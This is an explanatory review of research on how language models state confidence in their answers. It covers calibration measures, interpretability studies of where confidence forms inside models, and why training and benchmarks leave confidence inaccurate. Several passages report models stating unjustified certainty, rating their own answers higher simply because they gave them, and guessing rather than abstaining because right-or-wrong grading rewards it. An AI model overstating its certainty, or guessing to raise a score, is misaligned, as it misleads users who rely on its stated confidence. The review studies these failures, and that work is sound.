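Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models could sometimes evaluate their own answers using P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the stated confidence of chat models could be more useful than their token probabilities, which helps people who don't have access to those probabilities. In a study released in 2023 and published in 2024, Miao Xiong and colleagues tested many ways of asking models for their confidence. They found widespread overconfidence and no method that was always best, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

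Overconfidence is still common, but some leading models now underestimate their own accuracy on entire sets of questions. The influence of wording that Xiong and colleagues described persists.

### Comparing the readings

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested three measures of confidence that an ordinary user could obtain. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash answered trivia questions and stated their confidence. In a second request, the researchers showed each model its answer and asked for the probability that the answer was true. This imitates P(True), but uses a number the model writes instead of a token probability. Finally, they asked each question three more times and counted how many of the new answers matched the original.

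| | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.937 | 0.956 |
| Confidence stated in a second request | 0.959 | 0.920 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.790 | 0.765 |

Confidence stated with the answer was also well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.048 for Sonnet and 0.029 for DeepSeek. The second request made DeepSeek underconfident, as its confidence averaged 78% and its accuracy was 91%.

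Agreement across repeats did worst because the models repeated some of their mistakes. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers, and two of Sonnet's eight, came up again in all three repeats. The AUROC figures are imprecise because there were so few errors, but a model can clearly give the same wrong answer four times in a row. Asking other chatbots doesn't fully solve the problem, because Sánchez found that the six models in the document test tended to fail on the same questions.

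Changing the wording between attempts may make agreement more useful as a measure of confidence. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, gave models with up to 12 billion weights five versions of each factual statement. Their best-calibrated measure used both token probability and agreement across the five versions. For the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, this measure had a calibration error of 0.053, compared with 0.193 for token probabilities from a single version. The models chose from a fixed list of answers, so the benefit might be smaller for open questions.

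### Asking the same question ten times

News reports in March 2026 said that ChatGPT had earned a "D" for judging scientific claims. The reports were based on *Unstable Intelligence*, by Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, in the Fall 2025 issue of the *Rutgers Business Review*. The researchers took 719 hypotheses from marketing and management papers and had ChatGPT judge each one true or false ten times with the same prompt. They ran the test on GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and on GPT-5 mini, a small model, in mid-2025. The headline of HealthDay's report, *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026), is misleading because none of the hypotheses came from a medical journal.

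GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time, up from 76.5% for GPT-3.5. All ten of its answers were right for 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong for 13.9%. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* says that ChatGPT "consistently estimated only 73% of the statements accurately". This is true but easy to misread, because the model was also consistent on the hypotheses it always got wrong, and gave the same answer ten times for about 87% overall.

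The model was not asked for its confidence in this study, but agreement among its ten answers to each hypothesis can be tested as a substitute. All ten answers matched for 87% of hypotheses, and those answers were right 84% of the time. For the other 13%, individual answers were right only about half the time. Disagreement was therefore a good reason to doubt an answer, but a user who trusted ten matching answers would still have been wrong about one time in six.

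Many of the repeated errors arose because the model usually said that a hypothesis was true. It was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the papers had not supported. Its overall accuracy still reached 80%, so at least three quarters of the hypotheses must have been supported, and a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 75%. The "D" comes from an adjusted score of 60%, which is probably too generous for this set because it assumes that a guesser would be right half the time. Cicek and colleagues caution that a published result isn't always correct, so some of the model's "errors" may not be errors.

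### How the test changes the result

The share of hard questions can decide whether a model seems overconfident. Imagine a model that always states 80% confidence, gets 95% of easy questions right and 35% of hard ones:

- On a test with only easy questions it is underconfident by 15 points.
- If a quarter of the questions are hard, its accuracy is 80% and it is perfectly calibrated.
- If half are hard, it is overconfident by 15 points.

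Han and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 stated 93% confidence on average on Humanity's Last Exam, where it got 8% right, and 100% on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems, where it got 96.4% right. Its calibration error was 83 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 4 on GSM8K, so a developer who published only the GSM8K figure could call the model well calibrated.

Its successor, o3, did adjust its confidence, from 55% on the exam to 84% on the simple problems. But it got 96.7% of the simple problems right, so it was now underconfident, with an error of 24 points. When the researchers also asked it to explain its confidence, its average confidence rose to 90% and the error fell to 9 points, even though it didn't provide the explanation. The same request made little difference to the other models.

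Even rewording the question without changing its meaning changes the confidence a model reports. Meyer and colleagues asked the models again for their confidence in the same answers, once in different words and once as the probability of being *wrong*. Reported confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4 to 9% of the answers crossed the 80% mark. An app that shows a warning below 80% would therefore flag different answers depending on how its developer phrased the question.

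Some models don't always state their confidence as a usable number. With one prompt wording, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence in fewer than 1% of its answers on two of the five tests that Karmakar and Chatterjee used. An average over only those answers would leave out more than 99% of the model's answers on those two tests.

Researchers also have to decide how to process token probabilities. If a model is likely to begin its reply with "The answer is", the letter "B" gets a low probability as the first token, even if B is far more likely than the other options. Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all the valid letters corrects for this. In one extreme case, this correction alone reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.891 to 0.066.

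Grading errors can make a model appear overconfident too. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer the software marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were correct. In one case the official answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but he won eight, as the model had said. They didn't recheck the answers marked right, so their corrections could only improve the models' results.

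### When models are well calibrated or underconfident

Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash were well calibrated on trivia they mostly knew, and Fable 5's most confident answers were reliable when it had only the relevant documents. Models are sometimes underconfident even on hard questions. On ConfidenceBench's unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that.

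The prompt probably contributed, since it defined 25 as a random guess among the four options. But it gave the same definition for the other questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was still severely overconfident about the wording of books while being slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. A model obviously can't be expected to answer a question about a kiosk in Madrid. Naming the fifth word of a chapter in a *Harry Potter* book is nearly as hard, but the model has probably processed a lot of text about the book and can easily produce a plausible wrong word.

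## How a stated confidence is produced inside the model

When a chatbot states 90% confidence in Leqembi's approval date, the model may have estimated how likely the date is to be right and reported that estimate. It may instead have produced a number that sounds plausible, since people who give an exact date usually sound sure of it. A user can't tell which happened from the answer, so researchers study open models, where they can read and change the values the model computes before it answers.

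### Probing, steering and patching

A model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, the token's activations, to the next. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Anthropic explained in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that training produces these computations without anyone designing them, and that the developers don't understand most of them.

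Researchers study what activations do in three main ways. The first is probing, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues used to find out when a model had learned a fact. For example, if a probe can predict from the activations whether the model's answer is right, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Steering tests whether the model does use it. The researchers average the activations for answers with high confidence and subtract the average for answers with low confidence. The difference, $v$, is a direction in which activations change as confidence rises. They then add it to the activations $h$ while the model is running:

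$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes confidence down. If the model's rating changes as expected, activations at that point influence the rating.

Patching means copying activations from one run of the model into another. If this changes the confidence rating in the second run, the copied activations must carry information that the model uses.

### Where the model stores its confidence

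In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) applied all three methods to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind, where the researchers work. They showed the model trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model had answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

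The prompt contained the question, the answer, a line break, instructions for the rating, and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon. The model could compute its confidence at the colon from the question and answer, or it could compute it as soon as the answer was complete and retrieve it later. The line break is a good place to test which it does, because activations there can't depend on the rating instructions, which come after it.

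Steering at the line break after the answer raised or lowered the confidence rating, while steering at the next token had no effect. The line break mattered most in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62, and the final colon in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the model forms its confidence just after the answer and moves it to the colon in later layers.

Activations at the line break also contain information about the answer itself, so the researchers ran a swap experiment to separate this from information about confidence. Suppose the model rates the answer "6 July 2023" as almost certain. The researchers replace the activations at the line break after it with those from an unrelated answer that the model rated as unlikely, leaving the Leqembi question and answer in the prompt. If the line break held only the content of the answer, the replacement might disrupt the rating, but it wouldn't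 push it in any particular direction.

In the experiment, inserting activations from low-confidence answers into high-confidence ones lowered their ratings, and inserting activations from high-confidence answers into low-confidence ones raised theirs. These shifts were larger than the disruption caused by swaps between answers with similar ratings. The activations at the line break therefore contain information specific to confidence, which still affects the rating when transferred to another question.

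The researchers also blocked the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an unimportant token did. With a shorter prompt, blocking the colon from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of ratings.

The line break is probably not the only route. When the researchers scrambled the answer and restored only the activations at the line break, about a quarter of the lost confidence returned. But they call this store-and-fetch process the dominant route in the settings they studied.

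They found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, and largely in Magistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights that reasons in writing before it answers. Erasing the line break's information did not affect Magistral's ratings, apparently because its written reasoning also contained it.

### More than token probability

The stored signal seems to contain more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Kumaran and colleagues predicted the model's ratings from six measures of token probability, such as the average over the answer and the lowest value in it. Together these explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

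Steering just before the answer, where the model picks the answer's first token, also did not change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from producing it. Neuroscientists call this a second-order account of confidence. Such an evaluation would let a model detect a mistake it has already made, which it could not do by simply reading out the original probabilities.

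However, a signal with more information isn't necessarily more accurate. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated ratings did (AUROC 0.75 compared with 0.71), so some of what the model adds may be bias. The researchers also built their steering direction entirely from right answers, so it reflects how confident the model was rather than whether that confidence was justified.

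### Components that inflate confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its confidence in wrong answers. It mainly studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

Before a model writes a number, it gives every possible token a score, which it then converts into a probability. The researchers took the average score of a set $H$ of high ratings, from 70 to 99, and subtracted the average score of a set $L$ of low ones, from 0 to 30:

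$$D = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} z_c - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the score of the first token of rating $c$. A large $D$ means the model is leaning towards a high rating.

They then replaced the model's wrong answers with the correct ones, as if the model had given them itself, and measured how $D$ changed. In many cases $D$ fell sharply, so the model was *less* confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong one. They selected these cases and traced which components caused the drop.

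In both models, most of the effect came from a few components in the middle and late layers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74 to 79% of the lean towards high numbers. Many of the same components contributed to the effect on different sets of questions.

A follow-up test on Qwen showed what these components respond to. One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect". The researchers tried four kinds of replacement:

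| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Average change in $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| The correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The model lost about as much confidence in "politician" as in "board game". These components seem to raise the model's confidence in its own answer, whether or not it is true.

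Small models may still be somewhat sensitive to the truth. Zhao and colleagues had set aside the cases in which the correct answer raised confidence. When they traced those cases, the ten most important components were entirely different. The inflating components are therefore only part of the system that produces the rating.

### Internal accuracy and stated confidence

A model's activations can predict its errors even when its stated confidence does not. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had models from three families, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. A probe then predicted this share from the activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in this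 share on new questions.

In a separate run, the model only rated how likely it was to solve the problem, without solving it. A second probe predicted this rating and explained up to 85% of the variation. Each probe is a list of weights $w$, one for each activation, and so defines a direction. Miao and Ungar compared the two directions using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert}$$

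The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the activations that predict accuracy are largely unrelated to those that predict the confidence the model states.

Two random directions among thousands of activations are usually almost perpendicular too, and other directions may predict accuracy equally well. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions most useful for predicting accuracy. The probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99% of its explanatory power. When they removed the confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96%.

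They conclude that the model has the information it needs for an accurate rating but fails to use it. That may credit the model with too much. The researchers trained the probe on the model's actual results, so the probe could learn that certain topics or long problems tend to produce errors. These clues would help the probe predict mistakes even if the model never combined them into an estimate of its own chances of being right.

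Miao and Ungar also report that the two directions became opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.63, when one prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination". But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured the activations before the model began to write. So the model's written reasoning can't have caused the change, though the instruction to solve the problem might have.

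### Ratings in words and in numbers

A model's confidence can also depend on the form in which it has to express it. In August 2026, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi compared three forms in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, using simple logic puzzles. In one puzzle, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box, and the model learns only that it isn't in the white one. The model has to say whether the pencil is in the blue box, which nobody could know from that clue.

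Qwen3-4B, a small model, wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such puzzles when it completed a sentence with a word like "is" or "might". When it could answer "I don't know", the share rose to 27%. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80% of the puzzles.

The rating question may have been ambiguous, since a model could be entirely confident that a puzzle has no definite answer. But the researchers also looked inside the model, using a tool that separates its computations into many simpler signals, called features. They identified 20 features that led to words like "might". Suppressing these made the model express certainty in every puzzle where it had correctly expressed doubt, while suppressing the 20 main features for certainty changed nothing. Certainty appears to be this model's default, which a small group of features has to override.

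Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 errors in the sentence task and 30 of 82 in the "I don't know" task. In the numerical task, it corrected only one of 241. The model already gave the rating 5 an average probability of 95% in these cases, so strengthening the features could do little to change the result.

### Whether the findings conflict

Kumaran and colleagues describe a fairly sophisticated evaluation of the answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe a mechanism that hardly responds to whether the answer is correct. Both accounts can be right, because the swap experiment shows that the model stores its confidence after answering, but not that this confidence is accurate. Zhao and colleagues edited activations only at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes the number. The model could form a useful estimate after answering and then inflate it at that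 later point.

The inflation could also begin earlier. Kumaran and colleagues cite related work in which a model's confidence in an answer rose because it had chosen that answer. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' result, in which the model lost confidence in every answer that wasn't its own. Neither group measured how accurate the estimate was at each step from the answer to the stated confidence, so it isn't clear where most of the distortion occurs.

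Miao and Ungar's results are harder to compare with these because their models rated problems without answering them. With no answer to evaluate, the models had nothing like the signal that Kumaran and colleagues found at the line break. The perpendicular directions may reflect a model's forecasts of its performance more than its confidence in a finished answer.

The studies also differ in their models and tasks. Kumaran and colleagues' main model has about nine times as many weights as the 3-billion-weight models that Zhao and colleagues mostly used, and may be better at evaluating its answers. However, Zhao and colleagues found a similar set of components in a 7-billion-weight model. Trivia answers are a few words long, whereas Miao and Ungar's mathematics problems need several steps.

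The studies suggest that a stated confidence such as "90%" depends on an internal signal that contains some information about the answer. Other influences, possibly including post-training, raise the number, and it doesn't reflect some of the information that could predict errors, so it isn't a direct measure of the model's chance of being right.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Before a model states any confidence, it has to decide whether to answer, which seems to depend partly on whether it recognises the name in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features for this recognition in Gemma 2, an earlier series of small Google models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

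One feature was active for known names of all four kinds, and another for unknown names, such as "Michael Joordan" and a nonexistent Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The features were clearest in the middle layers.

Steering showed that these features affect the model's behavior. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the 2-billion-parameter version refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to answer about. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

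The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall by making certain components attend less to the name. These components normally carry facts associated with the name to the end of the question, where the model begins its answer. The researchers found both features in the base model, and the same features control refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have reused an existing mechanism.

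Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal mechanisms of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declined unfamiliar questions by default, and signals for known names overrode this. It declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, until the researchers added signals that made the name seem familiar.

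This default is the opposite of the one in Qwen3-4B, which expressed certainty unless something overrode it. The models differ, and recognising a name is a different task from solving a puzzle about boxes, but in both models a fault in the override can produce a confident error.

The override can also fail without any interference from researchers, because the signal concerns the name and not the particular fact the user asked about. For example, a drug may be famous enough to seem familiar even though its approval date in a small country hardly appears in the training data. The name could then switch off the refusal, and the model would fill in a plausible date.

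### How far steering helps

Two of the groups used steering to correct stated confidence. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the overconfident direction from the ten most important components. Miao and Ungar used their accuracy probe to set a target for each question, then steered the stated rating towards it. The table gives the calibration errors at each group's best reported setting.

| Study and questions | Model | ECE before | ECE after |
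|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, factual questions | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.647 | 0.068 |
| Miao and Ungar, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Miao and Ungar averaged 50 ratings and 50 attempts for each question. Improvements were also smaller on some tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Zhao and colleagues reduced Qwen2.5-3B's error only from 0.281 to 0.188.

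Calibration can also improve while discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, gets worse. With slightly weaker steering, Llama 3.2 3B had a higher calibration error of 0.063, but its Brier score improved from 0.161 to 0.146. Its answers were the same in both cases, so the stronger steering must have reduced discrimination.

Simpler methods can work as well as steering or better. Zhao and colleagues compared steering with Platt scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and converts its stated ratings with a formula fitted to questions with known answers. Platt scaling gave a lower calibration error in all four comparisons. Zhao and colleagues present steering mainly as further evidence that they found the right components. Miao and Ungar's method depends on a probe that already estimates the model's accuracy, so a developer could show users that estimate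 without steering the model.

Users of commercial chatbots can't apply any of this, because steering requires access to the model's activations while it is running. Only the company that runs the chatbot has that access, unless the model is open. Asking a chatbot to be more cautious may change the confidence it states, but the user can't see whether the new number matches the model's internal estimate more closely than the old one.

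## Why training leaves confidence inaccurate and what corrects it

Steering can reduce overconfidence while a model is running, but the overconfidence comes from training. Pretraining tends to give a model token probabilities that match how often its answers are right, but it doesn't teach the model to report those probabilities when a user asks how sure it is. Post-training often makes both the probabilities and the reports less accurate. Researchers have had some success correcting this by changing post-training to reward accurate confidence.

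### Calibration from next-token prediction

The loss used in pretraining penalises overconfidence. Suppose a base model completes many sentences about drug approvals that could only end in "July" or "January". It always gives its preferred month a probability of 70%, but that month is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss on these tokens is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

If the model lowered the probability to 60%, the average loss would fall to 0.673. Training therefore pushes the probability towards 60%. If the model were underconfident, training would raise the probability instead.

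This works for answers of one token, but a model can express a longer answer in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied whether base models are also calibrated over meanings. They asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the answers that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer.

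They proved that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when a certain kind of adjustment can't reduce its loss. One such adjustment is to make every wording of the most common answer less likely whenever that answer's share is 70%. The rest of their explanation is a conjecture, with partial proofs, and assumes that pretraining finds any adjustment that is easy to learn. This kind of adjustment should be easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. It can plausibly do that when asked for the capital of France, but not for a long mathematics problem, where the answer depends on the working.

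The researchers therefore expected base models to be calibrated when they answered immediately. They thought calibration could fail if a model reasoned in writing first or had been through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

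Mistral 7B was less well calibrated after developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers than it was as a base model or after training on example answers alone. Of these two kinds of training, only training on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining.

Base models that wrote out their reasoning about mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of their attempts was well below 100%.

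### Why a stated percentage is different

A base model's calibration applies to the answers it writes, not to its comments on them. When a training document contains "I'm 95% sure", the loss depends on how well the model predicts the number the writer chose. Suppose 80% of people who give an exact date say they are certain, but only half of them are right. A base model that matched this text perfectly would also claim certainty 80% of the time, and would therefore be badly overconfident.

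*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) credits Miao Xiong and colleagues with suggesting that this kind of imitation may cause overconfidence. The paper's own tests of base models fit the suggestion. For example, Gemma 3 27B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.103 when the researchers used its token probabilities and 0.521 when they asked it for a percentage. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found an ECE of 0.53 for the percentages that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B stated, and those percentages barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

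These results show that stated confidence can be poor before any post-training, but they don't prove that imitation is the reason, since a base model may just handle the request badly. Imitating people in the pretraining data also can't explain why post-training makes calibration worse.

### The same models before and after post-training

Earlier comparisons could not show whether post-training itself caused the inaccurate confidence, because researchers had always tested assistants in the chat format, with markers that divide the text into user and assistant turns, and base models without it. To separate the effects of post-training and format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in three set-ups: the base model, the post-trained model with the same plain prompt, and the post-trained model in chat format. The table shows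 the expected calibration error (ECE) of their token probabilities for the answer letters.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

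Post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.131, and the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy also improved, by 3.7 percentage points with post-training and another 1.1 with the chat format. The increase in ECE varied greatly between models. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE rose by 0.05 and Gemma 3 4B's by 0.36. The experiment can't show which part of each company's post-training was responsible.

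The researchers then asked for confidence directly, measuring it as the probability of the word "True", a percentage, or a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Post-trained models had a higher expected calibration error than their base versions in every case. The chat format had a less consistent effect, and it reduced the error of three models with the "True" measure.

In chat format, the stated percentages had errors of 0.41 to 0.71. These errors look larger than they would in ordinary use because the researchers asked for a percentage for each of the four options in a question, including the three wrong ones. A model that gave 90% for every option would have an error of 0.65.

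### More confidence in its own answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. They showed each post-trained model a question and an answer, with the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. The model then rated how likely the answer was to be right. The table shows how many percentage points higher its confidence was when the answer appeared to be its own.

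| Measure of confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Choice of phrase | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The effect on percentages ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. The models' confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%, since only one could be right. Depending on the measure, it totaled 135 to 243% when the options appeared in the user's turn and 198 to 315% when they appeared in the assistant's.

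The researchers suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it had good reason to give. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that some components raise a model's confidence in its own answer even when the answer is wrong. The wording of the requests may have contributed to the difference in percentages, because one referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer".

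One recommended correction is to show the model its answer as though the user had supplied it. To check the date a chatbot gave for Leqembi's approval, someone could open a new chat, paste in the question and the date, and ask how likely the date is to be right. In the MMLU test, moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the measure. Calibration also improved on mathematics problems and open questions, but mostly by smaller amounts.

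Anything that made the models less confident would have produced some of this improvement, since three quarters of the MMLU options were wrong. The extra confidence was also largely unrelated to whether the answer was right, so removing it may not help a user tell which answers are wrong. The method could even make a model underconfident on questions it usually gets right, as Meyer and colleagues saw when they asked DeepSeek Flash for its confidence in a second request.

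### Why rare facts produce errors

Post-training also leaves many wrong answers uncorrected, and a model can be overconfident about them. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining causes such errors and why later training doesn't eliminate them. Their best-known result is the limit for facts that appear once in the training text.

The argument's premise is that pretraining fits the frequencies of the training text, which makes a base model roughly calibrated. Any model that writes statements can also be used to judge them, because researchers can look up the probability it gives to a statement and count the statement as valid if that probability is above a threshold. If the model mostly wrote true statements, it would have to be good at telling true from false when used this way.

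To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues test the judge on an even mixture of true statements and random errors. If $m$ is the share it misjudges, then the share of the model's own statements that are false satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $|E|$ is the number of plausible but false ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold with their actual share of the training text.

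The limit also depends on the premise that some facts follow no pattern. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the judge can't distinguish the right day from the 364 wrong ones, so $m$ is about one half. If we ignore the option of saying "I don't know", $|V|/|E|$ is 1/364. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore get more than 99% of such birthdays wrong.

According to a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next item won't be in the sample. The share of birthdays that appear only once in the training data is therefore a rough estimate of the share of birthday questions that will be about people whose birthdays don't appear there at all.

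A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but $\delta$ would then be large because its output would be nothing like its training text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that only base models are bound to hallucinate, and that an assistant which doesn't hallucinate must be miscalibrated in this sense. Its stated confidence can still be accurate. An assistant that says "I'm 30% sure" departs from the frequencies in the training text, but roughly 30% of such answers may be correct.

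Some other errors occur on tasks with an obvious pattern because the model processes tokens instead of letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled out the word and found the single D.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers could use post-training to teach a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with a chance $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, so even a very poor guess scores higher than abstaining.

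"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while WildBench could give partial credit. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing even in models with search, because a guess can still earn points when the search finds nothing useful.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers use accuracy scores to choose training data, methods and models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got over three quarters of those answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. A developer who compared only accuracy would still choose o4-mini.

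### A penalty for wrong answers

Grading can discourage guessing if wrong answers cost points. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model with a chance $p$ of being right should answer only if its expected score is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a threshold $t$, the grader sets $L/(1+L) = t$ and solves for the penalty:

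$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) At the 75% threshold, a chatbot with a 70% chance of being right about Leqembi would lose 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2.

Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. They want established benchmarks to adopt this practice because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers care about.

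On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored below zero, which is worse than if it had never answered. A negative score at the 75% threshold means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right. The test therefore shows overconfidence without asking models to state their confidence as a percentage.

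The researchers also tested a simple way to make models abstain. A model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. With ordinary grading, the method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so an accuracy leaderboard would discourage its use. With the penalties stated, the method improved all four models' scores. It also helped when the penalty was zero, but then the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

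### Objections and changes to benchmarks

The theory depends on what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no separate notion of truth. That framework counts a statement as a fact if it could occur in the documents the training data comes from, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. By that definition, a model that repeats an error from its training data isn't hallucinating.

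Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the training text is free of errors. Real training text contains many, so they expect models trained on it to make more errors than their lower limit. They also acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. A biography with one wrong date is better than one that is mostly invented, and a model can signal doubt by leaving out a detail or asking what the user means.

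The claim about grading is harder to test. Researchers can easily show that guessing raises a score, but not how much of a model's guessing comes from developers pursuing that score. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy somewhat. Developers can also penalise wrong answers in their own training without waiting for leaderboards to change, though their models might then rank lower.

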